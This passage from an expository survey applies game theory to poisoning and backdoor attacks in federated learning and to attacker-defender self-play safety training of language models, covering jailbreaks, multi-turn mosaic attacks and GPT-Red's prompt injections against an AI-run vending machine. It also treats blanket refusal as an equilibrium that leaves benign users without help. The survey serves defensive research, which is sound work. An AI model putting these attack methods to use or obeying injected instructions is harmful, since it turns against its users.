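Robust aggregation gives a similar guarantee in federated learning. The server can take the median of the proposed values for each parameter instead of averaging the updates. If fewer than half of the values are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Suppose five honest participants send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four attackers each send 100. The average is about 46, but the median is 5.

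The guarantee holds in every round, including a known last one, because it doesn't rely on future punishment. But the attackers have still moved the result from 3, the median of the honest values, to the edge of the honest range. When participants have very different data, that range is wide, and an attack that stays within it can still do damage. The guarantee also disappears once an attacker controls half of the accounts, and it gives nobody a reason to do the work of training honestly.

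Incentives and robust aggregation can make up for each other's weaknesses. Deposits make extra accounts expensive and deter attackers who care about money, which helps keep false updates in the minority. Robust aggregation limits the damage from the remaining attackers, and it can also remove the incentive to attack. In the vehicle game, an attacker with a cost of 0.5 has no reason to attack in any round if the protocol always applies a defence that holds the attack's success rate to 0.2.

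### Players who learn as they go

Even if honesty is the only equilibrium, players who learn by trial and error may not reach it, whether they are people or models trained by self-play. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) recounts some of the earliest negative results, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell obtained in 2003. They showed that certain classes of uncoupled learning rules, in which players adjust their behaviour without using each other's payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

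The vehicle game illustrates the difficulty. The attacker's equilibrium probability of attacking depends only on the defender's payoffs. An uncoupled attacker does not use those payoffs, so it can respond to them only through what the defender does.

Milionis and colleagues prove a broader result, which holds even if players know each other's payoffs. It covers every continuous rule that sets the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, every such rule has starting points from which play does not end up at a Nash equilibrium. For some games with payoffs from 0 to 1, they also rule out convergence, in their sense, to approximate equilibria with an epsilon of up to about 0.09. The theorem does not cover rules that remember earlier rounds or use chance, and some rules that use chance do reach approximate equilibria.

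Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) later narrowed the exact result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that the rock-paper-scissors variant depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has. In games without them, convergent rules exist. The simplest picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but working out the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that no rule can both always converge and be quick to compute at each step, unless there is a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria.

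Worst cases may also be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with a pure-strategy equilibrium. No simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all of these games, but one simple rule does in all but a tiny fraction of them when there are many players relative to the number of actions.

No-regret learning offers a weaker guarantee that holds in every game. A player has no regret if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. If all players learn this way, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. Milionis and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies only to averages, and that play from round to round may cycle or even be chaotic.

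In the vehicle game, the defender has no regret only if attacks occur in at least one in six defended rounds and at most one in six undefended ones. Together with the attacker's no-regret conditions, this implies that the defender defends exactly half the time and the attacker attacks one time in six, as in the Nash equilibrium. The average attack rate of no-regret learners therefore approaches the equilibrium rate over a long game, even though their strategies may never settle down. Ten rounds are too few to conclude much from this result.

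No-regret learning does not support honesty that depends on threats. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it leaves out any punishment that cheating would have triggered. In Sorin's prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns 1 more than honesty whatever the other player does, so no-regret learners end up cheating almost all the time, even if the game has no last round.

Simple learning can work well when interests are better aligned. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) studies participants who repeatedly choose between joint training and training alone. Joint training gives them more data, but the shared model is less suited to participants whose data are far from the group's average. In equilibrium, either nobody joins or a group with similar data does.

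Yi and colleagues propose a rule that needs little information. After each round, the server announces how many joined and the average of their data. Each participant then switches if switching alone would have made it better off in that round. If at least one participant joins at the start, the group comes within one member of an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

The group's size may never settle exactly. Suppose 20 participants have data with averages of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. Training alone has a cost of 7.9, and joining a group of k has a cost of 7.9/k plus the distance from the group's average. The equilibrium group has 15 members. In a group of 16 with consecutive averages, the two outermost members each have a cost of about 8.0, so both leave. Each would then do better as the only one to rejoin the remaining 14, so both rejoin, and the group alternates between 16 and 14 members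 forever. If nobody joins at the start, nobody ever will, because a group of one is no better than training alone.

The model of Yi and colleagues includes no cheating, and the same rule does much worse in the vehicle game. In that game, the players cycle endlessly through all four outcomes, and attacks occur in half of all rounds instead of one in six.

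## Simulated attack and defence games in federated learning

Most of the models so far take payoffs as given. In federated learning, nobody knows in advance how much damage a poisoned update will do, so researchers measure it. They choose some attacks and defences, run them against each other, and use the resulting accuracy or attack success as payoffs. They can then find the game's equilibria, as Sagduyu and colleagues do with the vehicle game, or let both sides adapt during training.

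### From training runs to payoffs

Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, study devices that jointly train a classifier to tell two kinds of radio signal apart. An attacker poisons some devices by changing the labels on their training data. The server decides how many devices to admit but doesn't know which are poisoned. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi measured accuracy after 100 rounds of training for different numbers of admitted and poisoned devices. The server's payoff is the accuracy minus a cost for each admitted device. The attacker gains from low accuracy but incurs a cost for each device it poisons.

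A whole training run thus becomes a single move in a one-round game. Suppose the server admits 5 of 10 devices at random, and one poisoned device among the five lowers accuracy from 95 to 91 percent. Poisoning one device lowers expected accuracy by 2 points, since the server admits it only half the time. The attacker has no reason to poison one device if doing so costs more than 0.02, but an honest equilibrium also requires that poisoning several devices cost more than it gains. In the two-device version, higher costs made devices join less often and made attacks more frequent.

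### Backdoor attackers who choose how much to poison

A backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, but work normally on others. *FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against attackers who adjust how much of their training data they poison. In each round, the server averages all the updates into a trial model, which probably contains the backdoor, and uses it to reconstruct the trigger. The server then adds the trigger to clean images and tests each client's model on them. The more often a client's model classifies these images as the attacker's target class, the less weight its update gets.

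Each compromised client tries poisoning different shares of its training data, in steps of 0.1, and picks the share that maximises its estimated weight plus a fixed multiple of that share. In the main tests, the attacker controlled 6 of 10 clients for 200 rounds. Attacks on FedGame succeeded 9 to 12 percent of the time, close to the rate at which an unattacked model chooses the target class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one of the attacks succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against every rival defence. FedGame's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 75 percent, compared with 81 percent for ordinary training without an attack.

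The theorem in *FedGame* bounds how far an attack can move the model's parameters, but it doesn't give a condition for honest participation. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, unlike the loss of a typical neural network.

The attackers' objective also makes some results hard to interpret. Suppose an honest client's weight is 0.9 and any poisoning cuts it to 0. With the default multiple of 1, poisoning everything is worth 1 and honesty is worth 0.9, so the client attacks. With a multiple of 0.6, which Jia and colleagues also tested, poisoning everything is worth only 0.6, so honesty is better. Low attack success in that test may mean the attackers had little reason to attack.

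*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) derives the attacker's choice from a formula. The server looks for statistically unusual updates and keeps a reputation score R for each client. In the game, a client that poisons a share ρ of its data gets a weight proportional to R + θ − λρ, where θ is a constant and λ is the strength of the defence. The attacker chooses ρ to maximise this weight times ρ.

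Since the weights must add up to 1, each depends on what every client does. Wehbi and colleagues simplify the game by treating the total as constant, and they prove that this simplified game has an equilibrium. In it, the server makes λ as large as possible and each compromised client poisons the share

ρ = (R + θ)/(2λ),

or all its data if the formula gives more than 1.

The attacker is never honest in this equilibrium, because poisoning a little of its data barely reduces its weight. With R = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and λ = 1, it poisons half its data. If its reputation rises to 1, it poisons 75 percent, so a better reputation leads to a heavier attack. The simplification makes little difference in the first case. If all clients have the same reputation and one attacker controls 30 percent of them, its best choice in the original game is to poison about 54 percent. The assumptions that damage is proportional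 to the poisoned share and that false alarms carry no penalty for the server matter more. The second is why the strongest defence is always best.

In simulations with two sets of traffic-sign images, up to 30 percent of clients were malicious. After 100 rounds, attack success was between 1.1 and 11 percent, compared with 23 to 76 percent for two rival defences and 100 percent without any defence. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 95 and 98 percent.

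The attack success rate varied with how the server calculated reputation. In a separate test, the rate was 16 percent when the server gave equal weight to past behaviour and variation in updates. When the weight on past behaviour was 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the rate was 22, 41, 21 and 45 percent respectively. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs were large. In one of the main tests, no attack succeeded in the first 18 rounds, but the rate had reached 10.8 percent by round 100, so a longer run might give a worse result.

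### StratFL: two sides with hidden actions

In *StratFL*, Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026) study an attacker who poisons only intermittently to avoid detection. They describe the contest as a repeated game with imperfect information, because neither side sees what the other did. An honest client sends a gradient *g*, the direction that should improve the model. A compromised client sends (1 − 2*a*)*g*, where the attacker chooses *a* between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0 the client sends the honest gradient, at 0.5 it contributes nothing, and at 1 it pushes the model in the opposite direction. The server chooses a weight for each client.

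The server and the attacker each have 1,000 images for testing models. In each round:

- The server checks whether each client's model has a lower error than the previous shared model. It averages the results over five rounds to estimate whether the client is compromised.
- The attacker compares its clients' models with the new shared model to estimate how much weight the server gives them.
- The server adjusts its weights to reduce the shared model's error. The attacker adjusts *a* to increase the error, but subtracts a penalty for weight that its clients lose.

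The printed formula for the server's estimate gives clients whose models improve a higher probability of being compromised. A sign appears to be reversed, because the explanation in the text requires a lower probability for these clients.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits, with 10 clients and 50 rounds. The attacker controlled between one and nine of the clients. Twarakavi and Nadendla compared StratFL with plain averaging and five defences: Krum, trimmed mean, coordinate-wise median, FLTrust and FLANDERS.

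On MNIST, every method was about 99 percent accurate with up to four compromised clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. StratFL stayed above 99 percent with up to seven, declined with eight and fell to 10 percent with nine. On CIFAR-10, every method got worse as the attacker compromised more clients. Twarakavi and Nadendla report that StratFL beat the alternatives with up to seven compromised clients and improved accuracy by 10 percent overall. FLTrust did better when a larger majority of clients was compromised. Twarakavi and Nadendla object that FLTrust needs the server to train on clean data of its own, but StratFL also needs clean data for its tests.

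The attack is weak when fewer than half the clients are compromised. If all honest clients send the same gradient g and the attacker controls a share *α* of the clients, plain averaging moves the model by (1 − 2*αa*)g, where *a* is the attack strength. Even if four of ten clients push the wrong way at full strength (*a* = 1), the model still moves in the right direction, with a step one fifth the normal size. The attacker starts at *a* = 0.5, where its clients return the model unchanged, and it can't send the very large updates that make plain averaging fragile.

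The server's weights settled within 5 rounds on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, and mostly reflected which clients were compromised. With one attacker, the mean squared error stayed at about 0.01. If all of that error came from the attacker's weight, the attacker kept almost a third of an honest client's weight. With nine attackers, the error fell to almost zero, so the server must have been relying on the one honest client. That client had up to 5,800 images, which is normally enough to train a good digit classifier, so the 10 percent accuracy is hard to explain.

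Twarakavi and Nadendla don't prove that play reaches an equilibrium, and the weights could stop changing without one. Both sides also respond only to the current round. An attacker who planned ahead could build up a clean record and attack in round 50, the last round. That attack would count in full, because in the published algorithm the server combines each round's updates using weights from earlier rounds.

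### Paying clients to be honest

Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, add a payment to each round. The server tests every update on 200 clean examples. If the loss, a measure of error, is below 2.5, it uses the update and pays the client 10. Taking part costs the client 2. Honest participation is profitable if

payment > cost / probability that an honest update passes.

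Honesty is better than poisoning only if an honest update is also more likely to pass than a poisoned one. Commey and colleagues prove that poisoning loses money, but they assume that poisoned updates almost always fail and that attackers care only about the payment. If a successful attack is worth B to the attacker, the payment times the difference in pass rates must exceed B. Each payment depends only on the current round, so if these conditions hold, honesty remains the better choice even when participants know which round is last.

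However, the game model leaves out a profitable way to cheat. A ten-class classifier that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of about 2.30, which is already low enough to pass. A client can therefore return the server's model without training it and still get paid.

| Client's choice | Approximate chance of passing | Approximate payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Train honestly | 0.98 | 7.8 |
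| Flip the labels | 0 | −2 |
| Return the server's model unchanged | 1 | 10 |

The first row uses one of the MNIST results, and the last assumes that skipping training saves the whole cost. When skipping training is an option, honesty is not an equilibrium. The server could fix this problem by paying only for improvement over the current model, but small improvements are hard to measure with 200 examples.

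In the simulations, 30 to 50 percent of clients always flipped labels. With half the clients attacking on MNIST, the mechanism reached 96.7 percent accuracy, compared with 43.5 percent for plain averaging and 81.6 percent for Krum. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, Krum's accuracy fell to 0.33 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent, so Krum had probably selected models that had learned the flipped labels, although Commey and colleagues call the result near-random. The attackers continued for 40 rounds despite losing 2 in nearly every round, so the experiment tested the server's filter and not whether payments deter attacks.

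Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, are concerned with clients who save effort rather than sabotage the model. The server updates a reputation score r for each client based on how well its updates align with the others', how often it takes part, and how consistent its updates are. A client's reward in each round is η × r × α, where η sets the size of payments and α is the alignment score. Cai and colleagues claim that honesty is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

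η > ε/(Δr × α),

where ε is the cost saved by cheating and Δr is the reputation lost.

The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't cover the last round. A client that has been honest until then has the same reputation in that round whether it cheats or not, so Δr is 0 and no payment is large enough to satisfy the condition. The client can still lose some reward if its alignment score falls, but that score measures only the direction of an update, not its size, so a client that trains for fewer steps in roughly the right direction may lose very little.

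The simulations ran for 200 rounds with up to 60 percent strategic clients. Some of these clients did only a fifth of the training, some skipped half the rounds, some coordinated their low-effort updates, and others were honest until round 60 and then became lazy. With 40 percent strategic clients, the system reached 77.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8 percent for the best alternative and 68.4 percent for plain averaging. Cai and colleagues give the same 77.1 percent for 60 percent strategic clients, so one of these figures may be wrong.

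The clients who changed in round 60 soon lost their reputation, but they still had 140 rounds left. A client trying to earn as much as possible would wait longer. Each update keeps 90 percent of the previous score, so almost half the old reputation remains after seven updates.

### An oracle that advises against attacking

*A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) treats the server as the attacker. The server follows the training protocol but may try to reconstruct clients' private data from their updates. Clients can distort their updates to protect themselves, though this has drawbacks. An "oracle", such as a theoretical analysis or an industry standard, gives both sides upper and lower limits on their payoffs.

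The idea behind the honesty condition is that the server won't attack if reconstructing even unprotected data costs more than it is worth, the same requirement as c_A ≥ r_A in the vehicle game. Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into an exact condition by checking the payoff at one attack length. Under their own assumptions, however, that length is less than one step and gives the lowest payoff, not the highest.

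For example, constants that satisfy their assumptions can give the server a guaranteed payoff of

0.6(1 − 2/√C) − 0.4(1 − 1/C)

per client for an attack of C steps on unprotected data. Their condition holds and predicts no attack, but an attack of 100 steps earns at least 0.084. A correct condition would have to rule out a profitable attack of any permitted length.

The oracle can also privately advise each player what to do. In a game with one client and one server, Zhang and colleagues look for cases where the oracle always advises the server not to attack and both players follow its advice. If the server never attacks, protection only costs the client money, so the client will follow the advice only if the oracle tells it not to protect itself. The server will then hold back only if attacking unprotected data is unprofitable, which is again the required condition. In the illustrative vehicle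 game, no system of private advice that both players would follow can reduce the attack rate below one in six. Unlike a deposit or a committed audit, advice doesn't change the payoffs or the defender's temptations.

### What a stronger test would vary

An attack that looks like a best response in a simulation is best only among the options the researchers included. FedGame's attackers can vary the trigger and the amount of poisoned data but don't plan for later rounds. Jia and colleagues leave such planning for future work. The clients in the two payment experiments follow scripts, so their behaviour can't show whether honesty is in their interest.

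Payoffs also change with the data and the attack. Wehbi and colleagues' defence limited the same type of attack to a 10.8 percent success rate on one traffic-sign dataset and 1.1 percent on the other. Such differences can change the equilibrium. If an undefended attack succeeds 60 percent of the time on one dataset and 80 percent on another, an attack cost of 0.7 makes honesty stable on the first but not the second.

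A stronger test would fix the defence and train new attackers to maximise their total payoff over the whole run. They should be free to stay honest, save effort, wait until the last rounds, or coordinate several accounts. The largest gain over honesty that any attacker made would be a lower bound on epsilon in an approximate all-honest equilibrium. Researchers could repeat the test with different datasets, attack costs and numbers of rounds, with and without telling clients when training ends. They would need several runs of each setting to separate real gains from chance.

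## Attacker-defender training of language models

Developers of language models already train new attackers, often together with the defender. In self-play safety training, an attacker model writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender model replies, and a judge, usually another model, scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning then trains both models towards behaviour that scores well. The honest participants are users with ordinary requests, and the defender should help them while resisting the attacker.

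### What Self-RedTeam proves

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request, rewrites it, and wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

Their theorem concerns a simpler one-round game. The judge scores an unsafe reply at −1 and a safe one between 0 and 1, and they assume a refusal scores 0. The game is zero-sum because the defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. According to the theorem, in any Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt, even one the attacker never sends.

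The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the score to −1. In equilibrium the attacker must already do at least that well, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

This argument assumes a fixed reply to each prompt, but language models' replies are usually partly random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best reply is a refusal, worth 0. The defender would answer some other prompt unsafely one third of the time, scoring −1, and safely the rest of the time, scoring 0.5. The average score for that prompt is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the defender loses nothing because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium with an unsafe defender. Subgame perfection would rule it out because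 it requires the best reply to every prompt.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge.

The experiments used five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless replies to almost all attacks from the attacker it trained with. Attacks from other sources still worked fairly often. On WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against the largest model fell from 74 to 37 percent. After training, the rate across the five models ranged from 21 to 54 percent. Against X-Teaming, a method that plans attacks over several turns, the largest model's rate fell only from 76 to 66 percent.

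Self-play still did better than training on a fixed set of attacks, which left the WildJailbreak rate at about 50 percent. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When only the attacker learned, 86 percent of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

The effect on honest users depended on the model and on what else the training included. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the largest model answered fell from 99 to 97 percent. For a Llama model that started without its safety training, it fell from 99 to 81 percent. Self-play alone also cut the largest model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 37 to 21 percent. Adding examples of ordinary conversation to the training raised the win rate to 38 percent, so the game had not rewarded much of what makes a model useful.

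### Conversations with a hidden purpose

A one-round game cannot represent an attacker who spreads a harmful goal over several requests that each look harmless. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this a mosaic attack in *Reflections and Fragments* and model it as a conversation with a fixed number of turns, N. The defender cannot see the user's type, which is either benign or malicious.

When the user is malicious, the defender gets −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the negative of the defender's score. When the user is benign, nothing counts as harmful, and the defender gets a separate score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Safety must hold against every malicious type, not just on average.

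Knowing which turn is last matters less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. The attacker and defender have opposite interests, so there is no cooperation to break down, and each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

La Malfa and colleagues first prove that a defender without memory cannot always be both perfectly safe and useful. Suppose the same request can arrive in two conversations. In one, a benign user gets no help unless the defender answers the request. In the other, an answer completes a harmful mosaic and a refusal prevents it. A defender that sees only the current request must answer with the same probability p in both cases. The attacker can send its planned requests regardless of the defender's replies, so the defender fails with probability at least p. Perfect safety requires p = 0, which leaves the benign user with no help.

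Remembering a fixed number of recent requests does not solve the problem in general. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct a game where only the first request reveals the user's purpose. In a ten-turn conversation, a defender that sees only the last nine requests has lost the first one by the final turn. The result does not cover defenders that can reread their own replies, because they could use those replies to carry information forward.

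The defender needs a running summary of the conversation, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. The summary must show whether answering the current request could lead to harm even if the defender refused every later one. The defender refuses if the summary shows this danger and answers otherwise. This policy is safe because the last request the defender answers in any conversation is followed only by refusals, and the defender answered it only because the summary showed that doing so would be safe in that case.

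For the defender to also be useful, every answer a benign user needs must be safe to give. When requests have the same summary and wording, one answer must also help all the benign users who send them. Memory therefore cannot help if a benign user's whole conversation is identical to an attacker's and the two users need different treatment.

An exact summary may need 2^m states to track m fragments of an attack, though storing it takes only m bits. Recognising a dangerous combination may be harder than remembering its parts. If the monitor misses each dangerous moment with probability at most 1 percent, its probability of failure over ten turns is at most 10 percent. Good average accuracy is not enough, because an attacker can seek out a rare mistake and exploit it every time.

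### Why refusing everything is an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues assume that a conversation consisting only of refusals is never harmful. In the game against malicious users, a defender that refuses every request therefore gets 0, its highest possible payoff. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it does, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. Always refusing is thus a Nash equilibrium when paired with any attacker strategy, although benign users get no help.

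A helpful defender that never fails also gets 0, so the safety payoff does not reward helpfulness over refusal. In the vehicle game, "defend, do not attack" was an equilibrium only when defending did not lower the defender's payoff. Refusal carries no penalty in the safety game because the game leaves out the benign users who lose out when the model refuses.

The proposed remedy first rules out every defender that could ever fail against a malicious user. From the remaining defenders, it chooses the one whose least-helped type of benign user gets the most help. A defender that always refuses passes the first step but scores 0 on the second.

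A defender with an exact watchman does better whenever the earlier conditions hold and a benign user needs an answer. La Malfa and colleagues prove that this defender is the best choice under two further assumptions. The first is that helpfulness adds up turn by turn over a fixed series of requests. The second is that whenever a benign conversation reaches a point that the watchman marks as dangerous, some attacker can reach a point that looks the same and succeed if the defender answers. Any defender that never fails must then refuse at such points, and the watchman defender gives the most helpful answer everywhere else. The proof compares only defenders that base their replies on the same summary and current request.

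The first step rules out a defender that helps every benign user but fails once in a million attacks, yet it allows one that refuses everyone. A developer whose model sometimes fails would have to decide how much extra refusal to accept for a lower failure rate.

### Training against mosaic attacks

La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in three-turn conversations using three open models. They trained a small set of extra parameters for each role and kept the underlying model fixed. The training data, called WildMosaic, came from 915 malicious and 1,000 benign requests, with 100 of each kept back for testing. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three saved versions of each trained model.

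| Model and test | Neither trained | Only attacker trained | Only defender trained | Benign requests refused, before and after defender training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, WildMosaic | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0 and 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 1.4 and 6.7 |
| Gemma 4, WildMosaic | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0 and 5.8 |
| Gemma 4, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 | 0.1 and 10.6 |
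| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildMosaic | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0 and 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 | not reported |

Both roles improved on average, but some of the improvement in defence came with more refusals. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's defender stopped about 6 more of every 100 attacks but also refused about 10 more of every 100 benign requests. DeepSeek's changes on that test and the improvement in Qwen's attacker were small enough to be due to chance. A third benchmark, AdvBench, is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the main text suggests, because 475 of its 520 harmful goals were in the training data.

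The training used the judge's scores, with separate rewards for partial harm and unnecessary refusals, and did not solve the two-step problem. La Malfa and colleagues calculate that even an exact equilibrium of the game with malicious users under these rewards is only guaranteed to be an approximate equilibrium of a related zero-sum game, with an epsilon of 0.5. That margin is large, given that the judge's measure of harmful progress is worth at most 1.5.

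A separate test of one Qwen version, using 1,040 harmful goals from AdvBench and WildJailbreak, paired trained and untrained players in every combination. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| Trained attacker | 23.5 | 10.9 |

If these were the only strategies, the trained pair would be the only equilibrium, and either player would do worse by going back to its untrained version. But real attackers have other options. La Malfa and colleagues also tested Crescendo, a published method that escalates gradually over a longer conversation. It succeeded 27 percent of the time against the trained Qwen defender, compared with 28 percent before training. Against Gemma, its success rate fell from 73 to 61 percent. The Crescendo test used different prompts and allowed more turns, so these rates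 are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the Qwen result suggests that an attacker could gain by switching methods, in which case the trained pair is not an equilibrium of the wider game.

### Rewards that are not zero-sum

A zero-sum game can take account of honest users only through the attacker's reward. Self-RedTeam does this by letting the attacker win when the defender refuses a harmless request. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that if the attacker's reward is simply the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request.

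They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat one kind of request as the other. If the request is harmful, the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies, and the defender earns one for deflecting by offering safe, related information. If the request is harmless, the attacker earns a reward when the defender deflects, and the defender earns one for helping. Neither gains from gibberish. The attacker may reword a request but must keep its meaning. If the defender can recognise at least some harmless requests, refusing everything is no longer a best reply, because it would earn more by answering them.

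The judge picks the better of two replies because language models compare replies more reliably than they assign numerical scores. The attacker and defender are separate models because Paulus and colleagues consider a model that can write harmful attacks unsafe as a defender. As further support for separation, La Malfa and colleagues found that when the two roles shared parameters, their updates conflicted in 66 percent of conversations, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, although the average conflict was small.

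Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from its starting model, with a strength of β. For a given request x, the defender's best probability for a reply y is then proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(R(x, y)/β),

where R is the reward. They reason that this best reply does not depend on the attacker's strategy, so there is exactly one best defender, and therefore one best attacker.

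The argument applies to idealised models that can set the probability of every reply separately. It also requires that the wording of a request reveal whether the original was harmful. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless original, the best reply would depend on how often the attacker used it for each.

Even at this equilibrium, the defender sometimes gives harmful answers. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer half the time, the reward for a safe reply is 2 higher than for a harmful one, and β is 0.5. The odds of a harmful answer then fall by a factor of e^4, or about 55, so the defender still gives one 1.8 percent of the time.

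In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues report that their method made the model harder to attack while preserving or improving its usefulness.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. These are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

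GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds within set limits, such as changing only one search result. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it cannot earn the reward by refusing everything. The two rewards are usually not exact opposites.

GPT-Red trained against many defenders, because attackers that faced only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks developed against one did not always work on the others. A model that withstands attacks designed for other models may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker trained against it.

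GPT-Red was a strong attacker in several tests. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. In an attack on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it cut the price of an expensive item, ordered a new one to be sold cheaply, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4 percent, lower than against any earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, after a correction for one grading error. In tests with stronger attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, it resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", though they note that grading errors can make a perfect score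 on these tests impossible.

Self-play improved defence against the attackers in these tests, but either side may still have had better strategies to find. During training, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Given the non-convergence theorems, there is no guarantee that such training will converge. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red found working attacks on every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5. The success rate below 4 percent is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in those scenarios, because an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do better.

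## How people and language models play games with a known end

Two selfish players who know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is last should, by backward induction, cheat from the start. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play the game repeatedly, and they cooperated some of the time. Economists have since run much larger experiments, and researchers now have language models play the same games.

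### Honest until near the end

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one with students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 matches, each a complete repeated game with a new, randomly chosen partner, and they knew how many rounds each match had.

Each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 63 and the victim 22 in the easy version, while in the difficult version the cheater earned 87 and the victim 5. Each student played only one version, with matches of either four or eight rounds. The table covers matches 16 to 30.

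| Version | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first cheating | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 19.5% | 3.2% | 1.3 | 100% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 45.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 | 41% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 57.1% | 4.0% | 3.1 | 41% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 88.2% | 3.0% | 5.3 | 19% |

Almost everyone cheated in the last round, as the theory predicts. But in the easy eight-round game, nearly nine in ten students began by cooperating.

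The last column helps to explain the differences in round 1. Suppose a student considers only two plans: cheating throughout, or cooperating until the partner cheats and then cheating for good. In the easy four-round game, the cooperative plan earns 204 against a partner with the same plan and 139 against one who always cheats. Cheating throughout earns 180 and 156 against the same partners. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above 17/41, or about 41 percent. In the difficult four-round game, both plans earn 204 against a cooperative partner, so a student could not gain by trying to cooperate.

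Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game would require the same confidence that the other player would cooperate. If people cooperate in long games because they struggle to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should start with more cooperation. It did in the later matches, by 57 to 45 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that a longer horizon helps mainly by making cooperation more valuable. However, with only three sessions per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

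### How fast cooperation unravels

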